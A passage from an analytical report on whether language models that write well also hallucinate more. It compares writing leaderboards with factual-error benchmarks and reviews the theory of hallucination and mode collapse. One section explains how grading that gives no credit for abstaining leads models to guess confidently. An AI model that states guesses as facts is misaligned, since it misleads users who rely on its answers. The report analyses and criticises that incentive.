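| Kimi K2 | 150th and 164th (two versions) | 33rd (885) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 237th | 34th (806) |

Surge AI's professionals rank these models in much the same order as Arena's voters, whom Surge AI criticizes for rushing. One exception is Grok 4.1 Fast, which the voters rate well above GPT-5.2 and the professionals rate slightly below it. The professionals found that Grok relied heavily on informality and pop-culture references, which may appeal to someone who reads quickly.

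The professionals and the model judges disagree far more. GPT-5.4 ranked first in Mazur's ranking but 26th on Hemingway-bench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 15th in Mazur's and third on Hemingway-bench. Taste explains only part of the disagreement, because Mazur tested GPT-5.4 at higher effort and Hemingway-bench includes business and everyday writing as well as fiction.

### How far to trust the judges

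One example shows the difference in taste more clearly. A user asked for a short story about the move from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi K2's story compared time to a hound circling a tree, "nose to bark, tail to the past", and used four metaphors in its first five sentences. It also continued for years after college, covering a law degree and an ex-wife. Surge AI's judges unanimously preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash. EQ-Bench's judge chose Kimi's, rating it much higher on originality, writing quality and even avoidance of clichés. The judge marked Kimi's story down for verbosity and poetic overload, so the criteria meant to catch overwriting worked, but the other criteria outweighed them.

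Kimi K2 ranked second on EQ-Bench's creative-writing leaderboard when Surge AI wrote about the story, but 33rd of 35 on Hemingway-bench in August. Arena's voters also rate it poorly.

In another example, a woman who was leaving her partner asked for a text message to tell him, and said that the children would stay with him. Amazon's Nova 2 Pro wrote a long letter, divided by headings, that promised him "plenty of time with the kids". The professional judge objected to both the format and the contradiction. EQ-Bench's judge praised the letter's clear organization and preferred it to GPT-5.2's short, plain message.

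Surge AI says that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with its experts as little as 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. "As little as" suggests that this was the worst of several results, and Surge AI sells human judgement, so it has a reason to publicize the failures of automatic judges. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) found higher agreement when they tested model judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. The best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the human preference 73% of the time, and judges they trained for the task reached 78%.

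In Surge AI's analysis, EQ-Bench's judge was also based on Claude 3.7, so a better model does not explain the difference. The readers and texts differed. Reddit's readers are mostly amateurs, while Surge AI's judges were professionals reading the output of language models. A model judge may predict popular taste fairly well but predict trained readers' opinions of AI prose poorly.

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) found the same division in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*. They had 60 models and 60 people write five-sentence stories that included given words. By automatic measures, the models' stories were stylistically complex but less novel, surprising and diverse than those of average human writers. Expert raters generally agreed with those measures, but non-experts and model judges rated the models' stories as more creative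 than the human ones.

Five sentences leave little room for a plot, and most of those models are now old, but the problem with model judges persists. The 2026 "100-Endings" paper, on narrative tension, notes that the judges on EQ-Bench rank AI stories above fiction from the New Yorker. Most editors would reject that ranking. It suggests that the judges reward easily spotted features, such as vivid images and neat sentences, and undervalue suspense, which depends on what the writer holds back.

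If a model judge's scores alone determine which models count as "better writers", a test of the supposed trade-off with hallucination may be comparing ornate prose with plain prose. A link between writing quality and errors would be more convincing if it also held for Arena's votes and the professionals' ratings.

### Emotional skill is not warmth

The original *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) tested emotional understanding by giving models a dialogue and asking them to predict how strongly a character would feel various emotions. Among the models of 2023, scores on this test correlated at 0.97 with scores on a broad test of knowledge. That counts against a simple conflict between emotional ability and knowledge, although the AA-Omniscience results show that a model can know a lot and still guess when it doesn't know the answer.

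The current version, EQ-Bench 3, tests how well a model responds to emotions, which is a different skill from predicting them. It puts the model into conversations about parenting, failing relationships or tension at work. The model has to set out what it and the other people think and feel before it replies, and afterwards it reviews its own performance. In other tasks, it analyzes the interaction between speakers in a transcript. As in the creative-writing test, a Claude model scores the results against a rubric and then compares models in pairs.

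The rating covers eight aspects of emotional intelligence, including empathy, depth of insight and tailoring the message to the listener. Another is "appropriate validation and/or challenge", so a model that agrees with everything should lose points. The judge also scores how warm, humanlike, compliant or moralizing each model is, but those scores describe style and do not affect the ranking.

A cold but perceptive reply can therefore do well on this test, and a friendly one that misreads the situation should do badly. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training increased errors, but that result concerns tone, so a high rating on EQ-Bench 3 doesn't show whether a model has the same problem. The usual doubts about relying on a single model as judge also apply. In one of the project's sample runs, Mistral Medium 3 grades itself against an older Mistral model and wins comfortably. It may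 well be the better model, but the result can't show how much of its lead comes from bias toward its own writing.

### One excellent story, ten times over

All these rankings judge responses one at a time or in pairs from different models, so none directly measures how similar a model's responses to the same request are. Gwern argues in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* that benchmarks in general neither measure nor penalize mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few typical answers, because they consider each text in isolation. For example, each of the repetitive poems that Matthews and Hamilton collected could have earned a good score.

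A voter on Arena sees one story from each model and can't tell whether a model gives other users almost the same plot. EQ-Bench counts repeated words and phrases across a model's responses, but two stories can share a plot without sharing much wording. Writing quality and diversity therefore need separate scores.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures diversity. A model answers the same prompt ten times, and a classifier sorts the responses into groups. Two responses belong in the same group if a user who had read one would gain nothing from reading the other. For example, two stories that differ only in a character's name would normally belong together. The number of groups is the model's diversity score, from 1 to 10.

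Nonsense could score well on that count, so a second measure includes quality. It imagines a user who reads the responses in order and, after each one, continues to the next with probability p. A response adds to the score only if it belongs to a new group:

- Utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × n_i × u_i

Here k is the number of responses, n_i is 1 if response i is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and u_i is its quality on a scale from 1 to 10. Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.8.

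A model that wrote the same excellent story ten times, with a quality of 9, would have a utility of about 2.0, because only the first copy counts. A model that wrote ten different stories, each with a quality of 6, would have a utility of 6.0. But the first model would probably win a blind vote on one story from each.

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 leading models and found much less variety than among human writers. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. Later training seems to be one cause. The lack of variety matters little to someone who wants a single wedding speech, but a novelist looking for 20 possible endings, or a teacher whose whole class asks the same chatbot for a story, would notice it quickly.

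### Nobody checks the facts

None of these tests checks a piece of writing against a factual reference. Someone who asks Arena for a poem about a real battle can vote for the version with the wrong date without knowing it. EQ-Bench's criteria for fiction cover coherence and following instructions, and Mazur's judges look for the ten required elements. This is reasonable for most fiction, but a eulogy, a speech or a personal essay can be moving and still be false, and a high rating for writing doesn't show that a model avoids this.

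Hemingway-bench comes closest, because truthfulness is one of the eight qualities its judges rate. But Surge AI describes no procedure for looking up claims, and its public ranking shows only one overall rating for each model. In its summary of the judges' comments, Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often seemed the most original model but also the most prone to factual errors, which loosely fits the popular belief about hallucination. Those are impressions of a single model, and the professionals did not favor it despite its originality. Qwen 3 Max ranked 31st of the 35 models in August.

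## Do the better writers hallucinate more? Comparisons across models

Claim (c) of the popular belief is that models that write better also make more things up. The main writing leaderboards don't measure factual accuracy, so this section tests the claim by combining writing scores from Arena's votes with errors from Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test, which doesn't score prose.

### Seven models with scores on both

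The table below compares the creative-writing ranks and hallucination figures of seven models. The ranks come from Arena's creative-writing leaderboard of November 22, 2026, which puts old and new models on one scale. The hallucination figures for the two Gemini models come from AA-Omniscience's current question set, and the others come from the original set.

| Model | Arena rank, creative writing | Correct | Conditional rate | Wrong, as share of all questions |
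|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 2nd (1,521) | 48% | 4.3% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 4th (1,518) | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6th (1,501) | 65% | 63.6% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 9th (1,492) | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 57th or 63rd | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Grok 4 | 123rd | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 163rd | 39% | 81% | 49% |

Arena lists Opus 4.1 twice, in 57th place with extended thinking and in 63rd without. It comes fifth of these seven either way.

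Argon is a counterexample to the popular belief that top-level creative writing requires a high hallucination rate. Its writing rating is 29 points higher than Fable 5.1's, so it should win about 54% of their contests, and it gives about a tenth as many wrong answers. Among the older models, Opus 4.1 writes better than GPT-5 and is less prone to error on both measures.

Whether Fable 5 hallucinates more than Opus 4.1 depends on the measure. Voters rate Fable 5's writing much higher, and when it doesn't answer a question correctly, it more often gives a wrong answer instead of no answer (64% against 48%). Taken alone, that conditional rate would support the belief that better writers hallucinate more. But Fable 5 answers so many more questions correctly that it gives fewer wrong answers overall (22% against 31%).

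Claude Opus 5.5 would be an eighth match, but Artificial Analysis's headline figures give only upper limits for it. It answered at most about 18% of the questions wrongly, and its conditional rate is at most about 53%. Even at those limits, it makes fewer errors than Fable 5.1, and Arena's voters prefer its writing.

### The rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It runs from +1, when the orders are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it for n models, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, square the differences, and add them up:

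- ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

In the next table, rank 1 means the best writing in one list and the most hallucination in the others. If better writers hallucinate more, the coefficient should be positive.

| Model | Writing | Conditional rate | d² | Overall error share | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 7 | 36 | 7 | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2 | 6 | 16 | 6 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
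| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 1 | 36 | 1 | 36 |
| Sum | | | 102 | | 112 |

With seven models, n × (n² − 1) is 336. The two results are:

- conditional rate: 1 − 612/336 = −0.82
- overall error share: 1 − 672/336 = −1

Both coefficients have the opposite sign from what we would expect if better writers hallucinated more. Every model on the list has a lower overall error share than all the models that write worse.

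The first coefficient is sensitive to small changes in the data. Fable 5 and Grok 4 have almost the same conditional rate, and Artificial Analysis's figure for Grok 4 is rounded. If the two models swapped ranks, the coefficient would change from −0.82 to −0.71. A rough 95% interval around −0.82 runs from about −0.97 to −0.2, and the one around −0.71 just includes zero. Leaving out the Gemini models, so that all the results come from the same questions, weakens the coefficient to −0.5, or to −0.2 with the swap. The second coefficient stays at −1.

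Some of the writing ranks are also uncertain. Two days earlier, on November 20, Fable 5.2 led Argon by nine points on Arena instead of four, and Carbon trailed Argon by five instead of three. On Arena's March 2026 board, the margin of error was typically 6 to 10 points for models with at least 5,000 votes. The leader had only 1,144 votes and a margin of 18 points, so its true rank could have been anywhere from first to eighth. If Argon and Carbon swapped places on the writing board, and Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 did too, the coefficient for the overall error share would still be −0.93.

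A bigger problem is the choice of models, since all seven are flagships or close to it. Suppose we added a tiny model that declines nearly every question, writes the worst and makes the fewest errors. The coefficient for the conditional rate would weaken from −0.82 to −0.21, and adding a second such model would change it to +0.15. For the overall error share, adding both models would change the coefficient from −1 to +0.07.

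So the sign depends on whether the list includes small models that rarely answer. Someone choosing between strong models has little reason to include the small ones, but seven models are too few to establish a general law about writing and hallucination in either direction. The individual pairs are better evidence, because a single model like Argon is enough to show that excellent writing and a very low error rate can go together.

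### What could create or hide a correlation

The negative coefficients most likely arise because models have improved over time. The three models at the bottom of the list date from the summer of 2025, and the four at the top from 2026. Newer models are better at both factual recall and writing, so any comparison that mixes old and new models will tend to show the two improving together.

Progress from year to year could also hide a real trade-off. Suppose two models from one year have writing ratings of 1,400 and 1,420 and answer 40% and 45% of questions incorrectly. Two models from the next year have ratings of 1,500 and 1,520 and answer 20% and 25% incorrectly. The better writer makes more errors in each year, yet the correlation between writing rating and error rate across all four models is about −0.9.

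In the real data, however, the better writers within each year's group have lower error rates on both measures. But the groups are tiny, with three models from 2025 and four from 2026, and the 2026 group is effectively a comparison between Google and Anthropic.

Each company decides how its models should behave when they are unsure. The two Gemini 4 models share a cautious approach and the two Fable models share a bolder one, so the four results are closer to two independent observations. If Google worked hard on both abstention and prose, its models would produce a negative correlation between hallucination and writing quality even though neither abstention nor prose improved the other.

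Size is harder to rule out, since larger models tend to know more and may write better too. A model that knows more gives a smaller share of wrong answers overall, even if it guesses as readily as before. Nearly all of the difference in wrong answers between GPT-5 and Fable 5.1 comes from how much they know rather than how cautious they are. If Fable 5.1 had guessed wrong at GPT-5's rate of 81%, it would have answered about 27% of the questions wrongly instead of 24%, still far below GPT-5's 49%.

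Reasoning effort can raise or lower a model's writing rank. On Arena's board, extended thinking lifts Claude Opus 4 from 95th to 74th, and high effort lifts GPT-5.1 from 104th to 83rd. But thinking lowers DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus from 107th to 147th and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 37th to 47th. Taking a model's writing score from one setting and its hallucination rate from another could therefore create or erase a correlation. In the comparison above, Argon, Carbon, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5 have the same effort label on both boards, but the match is less certain for the other models.

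Abstention is the factor most likely to make factual reliability and writing quality vary independently, since a model asked for a story has little to abstain from. If so, a large change in a model's conditional hallucination rate from one release to the next should barely change its writing score.

### Successive releases

Comparing a model with its predecessor removes some of these complications, because the same company made both and the two often have much in common. It is still not a controlled experiment, since companies usually change many things between releases and rarely publish a list of the changes.

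OpenAI's Terra models show the largest change in guessing. Their conditional rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 89.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to about 34.5% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The newer model also answers more questions correctly, so the share of all questions it answers wrongly must have fallen by more than 60%.

If good writing depended on hallucination, such a drop should have made GPT-6.1 Terra a much worse writer. Arena's top 15 for creative writing doesn't show whether it did. No OpenAI model is on that list, so both Terra models score below 1,482 points, but a low rank for the new model would show a decline only if the old one had ranked higher. The Terra releases are strong evidence that a model can guess far less without losing knowledge, but they don't show whether its writing gets worse.

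The conditional rate rose by nine percentage points from Anthropic's Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's writing rating is nine points lower than Fable 5's, whereas the belief that better writers hallucinate more predicts a higher one. A gap of that size corresponds to 51.3% of the votes going to the older model, which is probably too close to a tie to distinguish from one. Arena also rates Fable 5 at high effort and Fable 5.1 at maximum. Guessing therefore seems to have increased noticeably while writing quality barely changed.

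Fable 5.2 then gained 33 points in writing over Fable 5.1, both at maximum effort. This is a larger gain than the previous one, and Fable 5.2 should win about 55% of votes against Fable 5.1. If a conditional rate were available for Fable 5.2, this comparison would be a better test than the previous one, because the writing score clearly changed.

The two Gemini 4 models belong to the same generation rather than successive ones, but they allow a similar check. Carbon's conditional rate is more than twice Argon's, but their writing ratings differ by only three points. Arena users who asked both models for a story could not tell from the results which was more likely to invent facts, such as a court case.

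### DeepSeek-R1 and V3

People who believe in the trade-off often cite two DeepSeek models. V3, released in December 2024, answers directly. DeepSeek made R1, released a month later, by training the same base model to reason at length before answering. On Vectara's original summary test, V3's hallucination rate was about 4% and R1's was about 14%.

Readers also tend to prefer R1's writing, which ranks 160th on Arena's current creative-writing board, 30 places above the original V3. So the same further training seems to have produced livelier writing that strays from its sources more than three times as often.

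GPT-5 is evidence against that interpretation. It also reasons before it answers, and at high effort it ranks 163rd on the same leaderboard, three places below R1. But its hallucination rate on Vectara's original test was 1.4%, a tenth of R1's and lower than V3's. A model can therefore reason at length and write at R1's level without a high rate on that test.

DeepSeek's later models also weaken the link between reasoning and better writing. The March 2025 update of V3, which still answers without extended reasoning, is 135th, ahead of R1. R1's May 2025 update is 139th. R1 was more appealing than the first V3, but DeepSeek could apparently achieve at least as large an improvement without extended reasoning.

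Comparing the two models shows that one company's way of training a reasoning model made it less faithful to documents. GPT-5 also did much worse on Vectara's harder set. But R1's training changed both its reasoning and its style, so the comparison can't show which one caused the extra errors. Part of the increase may also come from true statements that R1 added, which Vectara's test counts as errors.

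### CREATE: originality and truth in the same answer

The comparisons so far take a model's writing score from one test and its error rate from another. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) built a test, CREATE, that scores each answer for both originality and truth. It measures associative creativity, the ability to connect things that are not obviously related, rather than prose. The researchers see this ability as part of how scientists look for a hypothesis. The usual human creativity tests are too easy for models, and the standard questions may have been in their training data.

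CREATE has 931 questions, which its developers built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions begin with a person, a gene or a chemical compound and cover eleven kinds of relation. One question is how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected to someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. A possible answer is that Vettel and Max Verstappen both drove for the team Scuderia Toro Rosso, and Verstappen is Piquet's partner. The developers used this chain to check that the question had at least one good answer, but they don't use it as an answer key. The model has to produce as many different good chains as it can from memory.

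A chain's quality depends on its weakest link. A language model acting as judge scores each link from 1 to 5, giving higher scores when it estimates that fewer people or things could take part in the link. The actor Dakota Johnson's link to Antonio Banderas, her former stepfather, scores higher than a link to a co-star because she has had fewer stepfathers than co-stars. Sharing a nationality scores very low unless the country is tiny. If any link is false, the chain's quality is zero.

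The creative-utility score then adds up the chains, using a variant of NoveltyBench's formula that gives partial credit for partly new answers:

- Creative utility = Σ γ^(i−1) × f_i × d_i

Here f_i is the quality of chain i and d_i is its distance, from 0 to 1, from the most similar chain already counted. The first chain gets a distance of 1. The factor γ works like p in NoveltyBench, and a value close to 1 favors long lists. A program orders the chains by picking the one that adds the most at each step.

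The program measures distance by converting each chain into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Wadhwa and colleagues saw no extra value in chains with a raw distance below 0.4, which were nearly always variations on one idea, so the formula shrinks those distances sharply. A raw distance of 0.4 becomes 0.24, and anything above 0.7 counts as completely different.

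Suppose a model produces three chains, and γ is 0.9. The first has a quality of 5. The second has a quality of 4 and is completely different from the others. The third has a quality of 5 but is a variation on the first, at a distance of 0.24. The score is 5 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 5 × 0.24, or about 9.6. If the second chain contains a false link, it scores zero, the third moves up to second place, and the total falls to about 6.1.

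A false chain earns nothing on CREATE but doesn't lower the score, so a model can include connections it isn't sure of without losing points. AA-Omniscience's net score, by contrast, penalizes wrong answers. A model that does well on CREATE may therefore be guessing freely, so it's important to look at factuality separately from utility.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared models in an appendix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5 on creative utility but lower on factuality. Scores for open models, whose weights anyone can download, fell steeply when every link in a chain had to be true.

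The first result is consistent with a trade-off, since the more inventive of two strong models was also less accurate. But it compares only one pair of models, and they come from different companies. The second result fits a trade-off less well. Many of the open models' connections scored well only until they were checked for truth, and the frontier models were ahead after the check. Much of the weaker models' apparent originality was fabrication, and they lacked sufficient knowledge of true connections.

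Wadhwa and colleagues found that spending more tokens on reasoning did not necessarily raise the score. They tested the open reasoning models with budgets of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and GPT-5-mini at three levels of effort. Telling models to be creative, or asking them again for something different, brought limited improvement. No single model found most of the strong chains, even where it had the best score.

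The judge of whether a connection is true is also a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was itself one of the models tested. The test rewards obscure connections, which a judge is most likely to get wrong, either by rejecting a true one it doesn't recognize or by accepting a false one that sounds right. Such mistakes could affect close comparisons, such as the one between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.

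GPT-5 may have done well on factuality in CREATE, despite its conditional rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience, because it could choose which connections to mention and keep to ones it could get right. On AA-Omniscience, the questions determine which facts it needs. Novelists and speechwriters often let a model choose which facts to use, as CREATE does.

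## Theory: why covering more can mean erring more

On CREATE, a model can choose which facts to mention. Several proofs concern models without that choice, which must either match the whole of their training text or be able to produce every valid statement. How much these proofs imply about creative writing depends on their assumptions.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated model must make up certain kinds of facts at a rate close to the fraction of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they predict a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it gives a certain probability appear about that often in real text. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because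 it rewards good prediction.

The proof assumes conditions that favor the model. The training text contains no errors, each document states at most one fact, and the world never changes. The facts are arbitrary, so the model can't infer one from the others, and false statements far outnumber true ones. The model also writes without a prompt.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. So the next birthday statement from the same source should also have about a 20% chance of being about someone new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

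A calibrated model has to reproduce that proportion. About a fifth of the birthday statements it writes will be about people whose birthdays it has never seen, and it will guess those dates wrong 364 times out of 365. It could avoid these errors by only repeating statements from its training text. But then it would give 100% of its probability to statements that make up only about 80% of what people write, a miscalibration of 20 percentage points.

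For n training documents, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

- Hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7 / √n

For birthdays, the third term makes this guarantee useless. Each true date has only 364 false alternatives, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82, far more than the initial 20%. The bound is more useful for facts with many more false versions, such as who had a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. If half of all posts about such facts appear only once, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the statements it writes about them.

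Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear several times in its training data, as the titles of most books and articles do. Their theorem therefore doesn't explain the invented references that chatbots became notorious for. It also doesn't apply to arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules, or to summaries, because a program can check them against the source.

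The theorem also uses an unusual definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact in this framework is anything that the source of the training documents could produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is a new and correct observation.

### Writing compared with sorting

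OpenAI's 2025 paper, by Kalai, Vempala, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extends the argument to prompts, "I don't know" answers and all types of error. It compares writing statements with the apparently easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones.

Imagine a pile of statements in which half are valid ones from the training text and half are errors chosen at random. We can use the language model as a sorter by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid statements, then

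- Generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that the sorter would accept and the share of the training text it would accept.

The proof adds up the two kinds of sorting mistake:

1. Suppose the sorter accepts 10% of the possible errors. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/E, so it must generate them at least 10% of the time.
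2. Suppose the sorter also rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training text. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its own output must also fall below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of that output, so nearly all of it consists of errors.
3. The sorter is now wrong about 10% of each half of the pile, so its overall error is 10%. The model's generation error is at least about 20%, or twice as much.

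A model will therefore make errors wherever it would be bad at sorting valid answers from invalid ones, though for different reasons. Unlike birthdays, letter counts follow a simple rule, yet when researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 in ten separate trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one, so better models can remove errors of this kind.

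For arbitrary facts, OpenAI's paper also gives a version of the once-only bound that works for birthdays. If s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and N is the number of examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

- Error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

With 100 million examples and s at 20%, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore be wrong at least 18% of the time on questions from the same source as its training data. The paper also describes a calibrated method with an error rate of at most about 20%, so the lower bound can't be raised much.

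A model can avoid the bound by being poorly calibrated. OpenAI's researchers imagine a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is a very poor model of how people write, so δ is large and the bound no longer guarantees any errors. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. Further training can reduce calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

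These theorems establish a conflict between avoiding errors and matching the statistics of the training text, but they include no measure of writing quality. Calibration could matter for diversity, since a model that matches what people write would also match its variety. But a model could in principle become less calibrated about birthdays without its stories becoming less varied.

### Why grading rewards guessing

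Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain, so the theorems don't explain why finished chatbots still guess. OpenAI's explanation is that most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the remaining 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting four right and 36 wrong. If only correct answers earn points, the guesser scores 64 and the abstainer 60. OpenAI's researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

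The proof that guessing is the best strategy under this scoring is simple. The claim that the scoring causes models to hallucinate is less certain, because it depends on how far developers train and select models for these benchmarks. The paper supports this claim with the survey of benchmarks, not with an experiment that trains the same model under different scoring rules.

As a remedy, the researchers propose that each question state a confidence target t. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. It gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is p, then

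- Expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% it should abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. In the example with 100 questions, the guesser's score would drop from 64 to −44, while the cautious model would keep its 60 points.

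The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a target of 50%. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both score 46. If each wrong answer subtracted three points, Gemini 4 Argon would score about 42 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2. But that recalculation would be unfair to Fable 5.1, because the test's instructions didn't mention such a penalty. OpenAI's researchers want the instructions to state the target so that the same model can answer freely when errors do little harm and hold back when they are serious.

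The remedy applies to factual questions, and the paper exempts fiction from the confident falsehoods that later training should remove.

### Generating without knowing the language

Another line of theory doesn't use probabilities. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an opponent and a generator. In this game, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, which stand for valid sentences.

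1. The opponent secretly chooses one language from a list that the generator can consult. The list may be infinitely long.
2. The opponent reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order, and leaves none out forever.
3. After each string, the generator has to produce a string from the same language that the opponent has not yet shown. Nobody tells the generator whether it was right.

The generator succeeds if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 had shown that a player who must name the language will fail for most interesting infinite lists of candidate languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating from the language is still possible for every list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

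A small example uses whole numbers in place of sentences. The list contains the set of all whole numbers, positive and negative, and every set that starts at some negative number and continues upwards. However many numbers the opponent reveals, the generator can't determine whether the set has a lowest member. But it can always produce a valid number by adding one to the highest number revealed, whichever set the opponent chose.

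For lists without such an obvious safe choice, the generator discards every language that lacks a string the opponent has shown. It then looks for languages that lie entirely inside every surviving language earlier on the list, searching further down the list at each step, and generates from the last one it finds. The true language eventually passes this test and keeps passing it. Any language further down the list that passes then lies inside the true one, so every string the generator produces from then on is valid.

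But the generator may use an ever smaller part of the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early errors, when it generates too broadly, to hallucination, and its later narrowness to mode collapse. They left open whether every successful generator has to give up breadth.

### Validity against breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that for many lists of languages, no generator can have both breadth and consistency. They define both properties using the set of strings that a generator could produce at a given moment. The generator has breadth if, as the number of examples grows, the probability that this set includes every valid string the generator has not yet seen approaches 1. It is consistent if the probability that the set contains anything invalid approaches 0.

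The number example shows why no generator can have both properties. The opponent proceeds as follows:

1. It reveals −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The set might start at −1, so a generator with both properties must eventually settle on exactly the numbers from −1 up.
2. As soon as it does, the opponent reveals −2 and continues upwards until the generator's range starts at exactly −2.
3. The opponent does the same with −3, −4 and every lower number.

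If the game continues forever, the opponent reveals every integer, so the true set is all the integers. Yet the generator keeps returning to a range with a lowest number, and each time it misses infinitely many valid numbers. A generator that avoids this by including all the negative integers will produce invalid output whenever the true set has a lowest number.

Kalavasis and colleagues work with random examples instead of examples chosen by an opponent. Their result applies to every list whose languages a player can't identify from valid examples alone. Gold's and Angluin's results show that most interesting infinite lists are of this kind, but finite lists are not. The result also requires that a program can determine whether the generator could produce a given string, which is true of models that write one token at a time.

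The theorem counts a model as hallucinating if it gives even one invalid string a tiny probability, which is an extremely strict standard. Kalai and Vempala note that many models give every string some probability, and so hallucinate by this standard. The theorem does not quantify how often a model hallucinates, which is the important question for users.

Later work rules out some ways around the result. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) considers a weaker requirement: the generator may stop reading examples at some point, as long as the examples so far and all its past and future output together cover the whole language. Charikar and Pabbaraju found a list of languages for which even this is impossible and identified the exact condition under which it is possible. Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that allowing a generator to miss finitely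 many valid strings doesn't help if its range eventually stops changing.

The conflict is much milder if the generator has to cover only part of the language. Kalavasis and colleagues report that Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei designed a generator in 2025 that eventually stops hallucinating and still covers a substantial share of the language. In the number example, a generator that only counts upwards misses nearly all the negative numbers but still covers about half of all whole numbers, if we list them outward from zero (0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on).

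Researchers have since measured errors and coverage by degree instead of using all-or-nothing standards. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) allows errors to continue forever and describes a generator by its precision and recall, roughly the share of its output that is valid and the share of the language it covers. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every hallucination rate and level of coverage, some list of languages allows that combination but nothing stricter. It leaves open when a generator can gain breadth by hallucinating more, so even in this idealized game there is no general rule that more errors bring more variety.

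Greater coverage may require more memory as well as lead to more errors. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes related work by Flammarion and colleagues, who found trade-offs between a learner's memory and how much of the target it learns.

Examples of invalid strings remove the conflict. If the opponent also reveals which numbers lie outside the set, the generator can start by assuming that the set contains all whole numbers, then raise the lower limit as needed. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with both kinds of example, a generator can achieve validity and breadth for every countable list. They suggest that human feedback after pretraining could supply the invalid examples by marking bad output. The proof assumes far more complete and reliable feedback than people give, so it shows what feedback could achieve in principle, but not how preference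 training affects real models.

### Breadth is not good writing

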